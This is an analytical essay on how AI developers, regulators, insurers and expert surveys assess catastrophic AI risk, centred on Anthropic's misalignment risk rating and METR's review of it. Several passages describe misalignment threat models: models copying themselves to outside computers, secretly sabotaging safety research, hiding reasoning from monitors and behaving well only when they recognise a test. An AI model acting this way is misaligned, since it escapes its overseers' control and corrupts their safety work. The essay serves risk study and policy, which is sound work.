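The large AI developers mostly assess catastrophic risks by testing models for dangerous abilities described in their safety frameworks, rather than by scoring likelihood and impact. When staff find such abilities, they add safeguards. The EU's code of practice and a Californian law both build on this approach, and neither requires a numerical probability. Anthropic also publishes an overall rating in words. In August 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) as "low".

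### From a threat scenario to a release

Unlike a bank's risk register, which starts with the bank's own potential losses, an AI developer's safety framework starts with potential harm to everyone else. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is now in its third version. One of its scenarios concerns a person with basic scientific training who wants to release a dangerous pathogen and lacks only the know-how. The people who have that know-how rarely want to kill anyone, so a model that gave it to everybody would remove a major obstacle to such attacks.

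The threshold follows from the scenario. A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a biological or chemical weapon. A higher threshold covers new weapons that could do far more damage than past ones.

Staff then test the model. In a test of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, one group used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and another used only the internet. The first group's plans scored about two and a half times as high. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger protection, so before the release it tightened security around the model's weights and added classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous answers.

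Staff need to establish only whether the model could help someone seeking such a weapon and whether the safeguards work. They don't have to estimate how many people want one, how likely those people are to succeed or how many would die. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system to test its safeguard classifiers by attacking them, and had compared that system with the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses.

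The threshold had triggered the right safeguard, but the classifiers did not cover the whole system. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 until April 2026.

Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, added periodic risk reports that also cover models Anthropic uses only internally. This matters because a model kept for internal use never reaches a release decision. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model that appears more powerful than the company's best public one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of a single model at release.

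### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, defines the harm it aims to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to such harm easier, and OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to such harm and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

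The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to a threshold for loss of control. One level applies to models whose reasoning and stealth are good enough that they might seriously undermine human control without further safeguards. The framework also sets earlier alert levels, which should give staff time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats several related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, as research subjects and sets no thresholds for them.

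### What the EU code and SB 53 require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they could later regain it.

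Signatories to the code must write acceptance criteria in advance and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The criteria are normally tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words such as "unlikely" and "high". The code sets no maximum risk, so each company decides how much is acceptable.

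California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sixty deaths would exceed this threshold but count only as a "moderate" impact in the British register, two steps below "catastrophic". The incidents covered include a model evading the control of its developer or user, but the law leaves out gradual loss of control, however bad the result, because it counts only single incidents.

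California law requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their thresholds, and to follow it. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally, so emergency planners should regularly learn how developers judge that risk. The law doesn't require developers to estimate a probability or adopt a particular level of acceptable risk.

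The law holds companies to what they publish, which also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework alongside its main policy. In a debate reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin called the framework weaker than the main policy and objected that it has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

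### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Anthropic began writing its risk reports partly to avoid what it called "difficult and subjective" judgments about whether a model had reached a threshold. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's rating for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was almost identical. METR (2026) agreed with that rating but considered several of the supporting claims weak. In April, Anthropic kept the label "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview, although it judged the risk "higher than for previous models".

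Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mainly covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It defines misalignment risk as the catastrophic harm to expect after safeguards have done their work. This is an expected loss:

risk = Σ *p* × *h* × *u*

Here *p* is the chance that a given kind of misalignment exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. Anthropic sums this over three kinds of misalignment but gives the values in words rather than numbers.

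| Kind of misalignment | Existence or expected harm | Would safeguards stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | expected harm is low | likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | very unlikely to exist | somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | expected harm is low | likely |

Pervasive misalignment would show up across many kinds of input, so testers would have a good chance of finding it. Misalignment limited to particular situations is harder to find because tests might not include those situations, such as ones with strong evidence that the model is not being tested.

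Most of the argument depends on a further claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act against the company without leaving visible traces. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the evidence is that models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It also lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or secretly sabotaging safety research, and argues that the list is sufficient. Mowshowitz finds most of Anthropic's conclusions plausible, but he doubts that the list is sufficient because there could be other routes.

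According to Mowshowitz, the claims together implied a "very low" risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. RAND's researchers kept confidence and likelihood separate in their assessment for the American government, whereas Anthropic combined them in one word. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of the increase reflects greater danger rather than greater uncertainty.

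According to Axios, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why those incidents would make the company less certain. The break-ins that its prospectus later disclosed happened because a partner had accidentally connected simulated tests to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed. The fourth dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had rated that model's risk "very low" without knowing about it. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe, which is reassuring, but the scan came long after the incidents.

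### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

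That last doubt limits how much anyone can learn from the rating. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that Anthropic's methods would rate the risk "low" 95 percent of the time if it were low, and 70 percent of the time if it were high. After reading "low", the reader should still put the chance of a high risk at 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.855), or 7.6 percent. These numbers are invented, but a "low" rating from any method that often misses high risks should do little to reassure anyone.

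The review also had limits. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

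The reviewers agreed that the risk is low mainly because the models lack capability. That reason may not hold for long, since the risk will rise as models become more capable. Better safeguards could compensate, but METR was less convinced by the part of the case that relies on safeguards.

### What "low" leaves open

The wording of Anthropic's formula is compatible with very different estimates of risk. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards would stop 70 percent of the harm. If any such misalignment would cause a catastrophe without safeguards, that leaves a 0.3 percent chance of one. Another reader might choose 10 percent and 55 percent, which gives 4.5 percent, fifteen times as much.

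The rating has no time horizon either. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, but the harm could come years later, for instance if one of them corrupted its successors' training data. It is also unclear how to combine ratings for successive models. If "low" meant a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from each half-year's models, the chance over ten years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

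Other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Unlike these limits, Anthropic's rating specifies a harm without a probability or a unit of time. However, developers lack the failure data to estimate such probabilities for misaligned AI.

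Ziosi and colleagues describe capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. These thresholds measure what a model can do and often leave out outside conditions, such as how many people want to misuse it. If a terrorist group started recruiting biologists, the danger from an existing model would increase but its test results would stay the same. Thresholds are also poorly suited to harms that do not show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights.

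Established safety standards compare the residual risk with a fixed limit. Many AI developers instead assess marginal risk, meaning how much risk a model adds relative to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each new model added 10 percent to the risk from the one before, every release might look acceptable, yet after ten releases the risk would be 2.6 times the original level. Anthropic's report covers both marginal and absolute risk, which reduces this problem, but it rates the absolute risk as "low" rather than giving a number.

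### The case for thresholds, and how they fail

Thresholds are useful even when nobody can agree on a probability. Two experts who disagree about whether the chance of an AI takeover is 0.1 or 10 percent can still agree in advance on what to do if a model passes a particular test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea of a "fixed, random probability of disaster" because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Flood risk also depends on what people do, but engineers can still estimate it with and without a new river wall. Amodei's argument therefore supports estimating AI risk under different policies, as well as setting thresholds.

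Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard thresholds can be to apply. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that by February, models had done so well on most of the relevant tests that the results revealed little. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) accepted the "very low" rating only because other evidence had since appeared.

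In August Anthropic reworded the threshold, which now concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

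Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company had just said its newest released model did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research. But they show that even a numerical threshold, in this case a doubling, leaves room for judgment.

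Anthropic announced the crossing before seeing it in a current model, which is some evidence that developers won't always find a way to stay below their own thresholds. But the company still chooses how its thresholds are worded, and it changed two of them in August alone. Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. Some revision is sensible because the first wording will sometimes be wrong, but a rule that the company can change when it becomes inconvenient is a weak commitment. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy also dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, another change that Amodei defended as necessary for flexibility.

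Even reliable thresholds would not show the total risk. Suppose four developers each face three threats, and each threat has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the threats are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.995¹², or 5.8 percent a year, even though each threat might be rated "low". Signatories to the EU code are expected to judge the overall risk from each of their models as well as the separate risks, but a developer cannot add the risk from its competitors' models when much of the evidence is confidential.

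## Insurers: emerging-risk lists, capital rules and exclusions

Insurers now place AI near the top of their lists of future risks, mainly because they expect lawsuits, fraud and cyber attacks rather than a loss of control over AI. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a loss expected only once in 200 years, and the possibility of a rarer AI catastrophe hardly changes that amount. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies, while others sell cover for particular AI failures, with limits far below the cost of a catastrophe.

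### What the lists contain

In *SONAR* (2025), the reinsurer Swiss Re (a company that insures other insurers) rated 13 risks by their impact on the insurance business. AI comes up in several of them.

| Risk in the June 2025 list | When | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Digital technology, including AI | already under way | high |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | short term | high |
| New technologies in healthcare | short term | medium |
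| Workforce gaps and skill shortages | medium term | medium |

Swiss Re calls digital technology "mostly a liability insurance story", meaning that it expects people harmed by AI to sue and the defendants to claim on their insurance. Reported AI incidents rose by more than 60 percent between 2023 and 2024, and about a third came from failures of the AI systems themselves. Swiss Re's examples of unintended outcomes involve factory accidents, self-driving cars and medical errors. Its list of 13 risks does not include loss of control over AI.

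Swiss Re's top rating, "high", wouldn't set an AI catastrophe apart from other risks, because Swiss Re also gives that rating to extreme heat and to consumers' declining trust in insurers. That makes sense for a list meant to warn underwriters about claims. Human extinction would produce no claims, but an AI agent that shut down hospitals and factories for a month would produce a great many, under several kinds of policy. Insurers therefore have a commercial reason to describe at least that scenario.

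For the French insurer AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), 3,595 experts each ranked five risks from a list of 25 by their potential impact over the next five to ten years. A first choice earned five points, a second choice four, and so on. AI and big data came fourth. In October 2026 it came first, ahead of climate change, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026). Only 9 percent of the experts who chose it thought public authorities were well prepared.

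The survey used the term "experts" loosely. In 2025, 82 percent of them worked at AXA, which included all staff, whatever their field. Respondents also could not specify which AI outcome they feared. Someone worried about loss of control could have picked "AI and big data", "smart and autonomous systems" or "disruptive technologies". Those who picked "AI and big data" mostly cited threats to human rights and interests.

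Such rankings also reflect what is in the news. AXA's experts ranked pandemics first in 2020, but by 2025 pandemics had dropped out of their top ten. British officials still give a pandemic the highest impact score in the national register. The danger has probably fallen less than the attention paid to it, and AI's rise from fourth to first in a year may be partly due to increased attention.

The best-known business survey, by the German insurer Allianz (2026), has the shortest horizon. Allianz asked 3,338 risk management experts in 97 countries and territories about the most important corporate concerns for the year ahead. Cyber incidents ranked first again. AI rose from tenth place to second, the biggest jump in the ranking, with 32 percent of respondents choosing it. Allianz describes new liabilities involving automated decisions, biased models, misuse of intellectual property and uncertainty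 over who is responsible when AI output causes harm.

The 32 percent is a share of votes, not a probability or an estimate of loss, so a risk that worries many companies slightly can outrank one that would ruin a few. Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, distinguish near-term risks from longer-term ones. In the *19th Annual Survey of Emerging Risks* (Bean and Hall, 2026), financial and geoeconomic risks lead in the near term, while AI-related risks rank highest three or more years out.

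The CRO Forum, an association of chief risk officers at large insurers, publishes a radar that sorts emerging risks by impact and timing, much as Swiss Re does. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share large risks, writes scenarios and estimates their costs. In 2023 it estimated that a cyber attack on a major payments network could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. In its 2024 study of generative AI, Lloyd's expected more frequent and more varied cyber losses, most of them small. The attackers in both are people using software, so neither describes an AI system that acts against its operators. But the payments scenario shows that insurers can estimate the cost of an event that has never happened if they can specify which systems would fail and for how long.

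### The one-in-200-year rule

Capital rules, not emerging-risk lists, oblige insurers to set money aside. Under Solvency II, the EU's regime since 2016, an insurer must hold enough capital to cover its losses over the coming year with a probability of at least 99.5 percent. Britain has kept the same standard.

The rule works well when an insurer covers many separate risks, but badly when a rare event could affect them all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies against failures of their AI agents, and each claim would cost £1 million. If the companies use different agents, each might have an independent 1 percent chance of a claim in a year. The insurer should expect about 100 claims, and the actual number will rarely be far from that. If all the companies use the same agent, one fault could trigger all 10,000 claims on the same day, which is known as correlated loss. The table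 compares three versions of this portfolio, all with the same expected loss.

| Chance of a claim in a year | Expected claims | One-in-200-year loss | Average of the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, all independent | £100 million | £127 million | £128 million |
| 0.9% independent, plus a 0.1% chance that all fail together | £100 million | £116 million | £1.1 billion |
| 1% chance that all fail together | £100 million | £10 billion | £10 billion |

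(The figures are total claims, before premiums.)

In the middle row the insurer could lose £10 billion, yet the one-in-200-year loss is lower than when all failures were independent. A shared failure with a one-in-1,000 chance lies beyond the one-in-200 cut-off, so its size does not affect the result. Even if it cost £1 trillion, the one-in-200-year loss would still be £116 million. Raising its probability has little effect until it passes the cut-off. At 0.6 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the one-in-200-year loss would be £10 billion. Two competent modelers could easily disagree by that much about the probability of a failure nobody has seen.

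Switzerland, where Swiss Re is based, uses the measure in the last column, the average loss across the worst 1 percent of years. This measure does reflect the size of a rare catastrophe, and in the middle row it is nearly ten times the Solvency II figure. But it helps only if the insurer has included the shared failure in its model. Policy limits also cap what an insurer owes, so neither rule includes harm that no policy covers.

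Many insurers use the EU's standard formula, which contains prescribed disaster scenarios, instead of building a full model of their own. For fire, the insurer adds up the buildings it covers within 200 meters of one another, because one fire could destroy them all. The formula has no equivalent scenario for customers who depend on the same AI model. Swiss Re's *Time to build* (2026) describes the same difficulty with data centers, where accumulation depends on "networks rather than geography alone". The centers share suppliers, electricity, telecommunications and cloud services, so one disruption can affect many policyholders and lines of business at once. A fault in a widely used AI model could affect customers who share no building or power line, and an insurer may not know which model its customers use.

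The same event could also reduce the value of an insurer's investments. Swiss Re's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) treats the AI boom as a risk to financial markets as well as to insurance. The standard formula assumes a fairly weak correlation, 0.25, between market losses and claims on general insurance. If each alone required £100 million of capital, together they would require √(100² + 100² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 100), or £158 million. If one AI failure caused both losses in full, the insurer would need £200 million.

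Regulators can answer that the capital rule was designed to keep insurers solvent in all but the worst years, and that holding capital for every imaginable catastrophe would make ordinary cover unaffordable. Solvency II also requires each insurer to write its own assessment of risks that the formula misses, over a period longer than a year, and this could include an AI scenario. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Global Insurance Market Report 2026 mid-year update* (2026) makes the effect of AI on insurers' cyber resilience one of this year's themes. That theme concerns attacks on the insurers themselves, not the risk of thousands of customers claiming for the same failure.

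### Writing AI out of the policy

Insurers have learned from cyber attacks that they may have to pay for a new risk their policies don't mention. The industry calls this "silent cyber", cover that an insurer didn't intend to provide or charge for. In 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war and Western governments had blamed Russia for the attack. American courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. That year Swiss Re warned of the same problem with AI and rated it as high impact.

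An exclusion removes doubt about cover by stating what the insurer will not pay for. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising offenses such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for the advertising offenses. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion it called "absolute" for several kinds of professional and management liability, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

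In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. An insurer can file an exclusion without using it, so the number of filings overstates how many customers have lost cover. But *AI tops AXA's risk ranking* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a finding by the insurance broker WTW that policyholders are questioning whether they have cover for losses from generative AI.

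### What an exclusion reveals

Insurers may exclude AI without expecting a disaster. They also exclude nuclear accidents from ordinary home insurance, even though they think an accident is unlikely, because a single one could damage every house in a region.

An executive at the broker Aon made the same distinction about AI to the Financial Times. He or she said the industry could pay $400 million or $500 million if one company's AI agent went wrong, but could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once. The first and last rows of the portfolio above show this difference.

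Insurers also exclude risks because they are unsure what price to charge, even when the likely losses are modest. Suppose the chance of a £10 million claim lies somewhere between 0.01 and 1 percent a year. The fair annual premium, before expenses, is then between £1,000 and £100,000. Customers tend to buy the cheapest policy, so the business goes to whichever insurer has underestimated the risk most. A cautious insurer that knows this may prefer not to quote.

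Insurers also have a commercial motive for excluding AI from ordinary policies, because they can then sell AI cover as a separate product, as they did with cyber cover. Much of the new wording targets mundane risks, such as a chatbot defaming somebody. The exclusions are decent evidence that insurers fear correlated claims and don't trust their own prices. But they are almost no evidence of whether insurers consider loss of control likely, because an insurer that expected civilization to collapse would gain nothing from a better contract.

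### Policies that do cover AI

Some insurers instead sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re, another reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, so that a developer can promise its customers a level of accuracy and pass on the cost of missing it. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's that pays for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy could pay out, for example, if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines cover for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

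These products need a measurable baseline. An insurer can test a chatbot before selling the policy, test it again after a complaint and compare the results. This comparison can detect errors and gradual decline, but it is much less useful for a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. An audit might still help by checking what an agent has permission to do, since its permissions don't depend on how it behaves during a test.

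The larger limit on insurance is the amount of cover available. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although some of the newspaper's sources gave a lower figure. OpenAI's safety framework is meant to prevent harm costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Cover of $300 million would pay for only 0.3 percent of even a $100 billion loss.

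### Compulsory cover and state backstops

Governments have dealt with uninsurable risks before, and two American programs are the usual models. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to buy as much private insurance as the market offers, now $500 million for each large plant. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides how to cover any costs beyond that.

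Terrorism insurance, by contrast, gained government backing. After the attacks of September 2001, reinsurers withdrew and many insurers began to exclude terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the government share large losses. The government currently pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible, with an annual cap of $100 billion for the whole program. Britain had set up a government-backed pool in 1993, after bombings by the Irish Republican Army.

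Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes applying the nuclear model of liability and insurance to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for a catastrophe, up to a limit, even if nobody could prove negligence, and they would have to insure that liability. The main benefit would come before any accident, because an insurer with billions at stake has reason to model the danger, inspect the developer and charge more for careless work. Mandatory insurance would also partly correct the judgment-proof problem, in which a company ignores harm that it could never pay for.

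But insurers can go bankrupt too. In the middle row of the table, a failure costing £10 billion would bankrupt an insurer holding £116 million, so the insurer has little reason to charge for the remaining £9.9 billion. Compulsory insurance would move the judgment-proof problem from the developer to its insurer unless regulators also required insurers to hold much more capital. A state guarantee can further weaken developers' incentive to limit risk if they get it for free, because taxpayers would carry the part of the risk that developers most need to think about.

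The nuclear pool also works partly because more than 90 reactors share the cost. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so each would have to promise to pay far more than a reactor operator does, and an AI catastrophe might ruin several of them at once.

A more basic objection is that no policy can compensate for an outcome that destroys the insurer or its customers. After human extinction, nobody would be left to file or pay a claim. If AI systems took control but left people alive, money might no longer buy back what they had lost.

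Supporters accept this and would make developers pay earlier. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have become uninsurable disasters. A developer whose agent shut down one hospital might then also pay for the risk that it would shut down a thousand. The proposal depends on a smaller accident happening first, and on a court's estimate of how close it came to something worse.

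Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also from 2024, proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a fee, before any accident, based on the risk it creates. The fees would help pay for safety research, so the program could be useful even if nobody ever received compensation. Officials would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers' own, using a scoring method designed to reward honest answers.

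An honest estimate of the chance of a catastrophe can still be wrong, and the fee is proportional to that estimate. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a developer with a 0.1 percent chance of causing it in a year should pay $10 billion. At 1 percent, the fee would be $100 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its record share sale.

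## Expert surveys: how the answer changes with the horizon

Governments that want to score the risk of an AI catastrophe, and insurers that want to price it, can't count past cases, so they have to ask experts. In one large survey published in 2026, leaders from business, government and academia ranked the harms of AI 30th out of 33 global risks over two years, but fifth over ten. In another, AI specialists gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

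### From 30th place to fifth

The World Economic Forum, the foundation behind the annual Davos meeting, surveys its own network of decision-makers each year. *The Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026) draws on 1,302 usable responses from August and September 2025. About 38 percent of respondents came from business and 24 percent from academia, and most of the others worked for governments, international organizations or civil society. Few are likely to be AI specialists.

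Respondents rated the severity of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The World Economic Forum told them to consider the impact on people, the economy and the environment worldwide, then averaged their scores. It also asked them which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

| Question | Place of "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" | Result |
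|---|---|---|
| Severity over two years | 30th of 33 | 3.50 out of 7 |
| Severity over ten years | 5th of 33 | 5.28 out of 7 |
| Likeliest cause of a global crisis in 2026 | 8th of 33 | 4% chose it |

AI rises more places between the two periods than any other risk. An official who trusted this survey would have little reason to list AI when looking two years ahead, as Britain does for malicious risks, but would put it near the top when looking ten years ahead. Britain assesses its other risks over five years, and the survey has no question about that period.

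The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks only 30th over two years because respondents may consider the danger distant, or may count it as part of more immediate risks such as misinformation (second) and armed conflict (fifth). If they count it under other risks, its rank understates how much they worry about AI.

AI's eighth place for 2026 is compatible with its low severity score because only about 50 people put it there. Asking people for the single most likely crisis captures the strongest fears of a minority, while an average severity score also counts everyone who thinks the danger is mild.

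The survey question was about impact, so neither severity rank is a probability. Some respondents may have rated how bad AI's effects would be if things went wrong, while others may have given the risk a lower score because they thought it unlikely. A rank also depends on how respondents scored the other 32 risks. Geoeconomic confrontation, which covers tariffs and sanctions, ranks 19th over ten years with a score of 4.57. The fourteen places between it and AI represent only 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Because the scale stops at 7, a respondent could give a deep recession and human extinction the same score.

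The fifth-place category is also broader than loss of control, covering any harm from AI to individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. The Forum's chapter on AI is mostly about unemployment, loss of purpose and military escalation, and mentions only as an extreme case that people might cede control over much of society. AI's rise in the rankings is also hard to trace, because the nearest entry in the 2022 ten-year top ten was "adverse tech advances", in eighth place, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026).

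AI can rank high even over a short horizon. The Forum also asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about the biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI came first in three countries and in the top five in 20. Its rank therefore depends on who is asked and whether they are judging national or global threats, as well as on the horizon.

### What 272 AI specialists estimated

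The second survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), did ask for probabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The researchers, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

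The 24 risks ranged from toxic content to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparably serious, such as a global collapse of democracy.

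They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for six of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
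| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10 percent and none was below 5 percent. The risk closest to loss of control is misalignment, which includes systems that deceive people or seek power.

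For nearly every risk, the experts also gave governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for acting, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Their answers about responsibility would help to fill in the owner column of a risk register.

### The same numbers on the British scale

In the British register, a probability of 5 to 25 percent scores 4 for likelihood. All 24 averages fall in that band, with or without mitigations. If officials also scored the impact as catastrophic, every AI risk in the study would be in the same square of the risk matrix as a pandemic. Measures that nearly halve the highest estimate would not move that risk to a different square.

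The comparison is loose, though, because British officials score one specific scenario, while each risk in the study covers every way that kind of catastrophe could happen. The officials also concentrate on harm in Britain. If a million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 8,000 would be in Britain, enough for the highest impact score. But Britain's share of a $100 billion loss would be about $3 billion, which would score only 4.

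The periods also differ. Britain would assess weapons and cyberattacks over two years. At a constant yearly rate, 21 percent over five years becomes about 9 percent over two, which is still in the same band. A register is also meant to estimate what will actually happen, whereas the business-as-usual scenario assumes that nobody does anything more about the danger.

It is also unclear whether a catastrophe has to be a single event. One expert wrote that the cost of AI discrimination would be very hard to keep below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, so some experts may have reached the catastrophic level by adding up ordinary losses. British officials would treat such losses as a chronic risk and not score them.

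### How far to trust the averages

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or joined through professional networks. People who worry about AI are presumably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers, and participants rated the risks they had chosen to work on. If the invitees who took part gave a risk a 20 percent chance on average and the rest would have said 5 percent, the average for everyone invited would be 8 percent. That would put the risk below the study's 10 percent mark but leave its British score unchanged.

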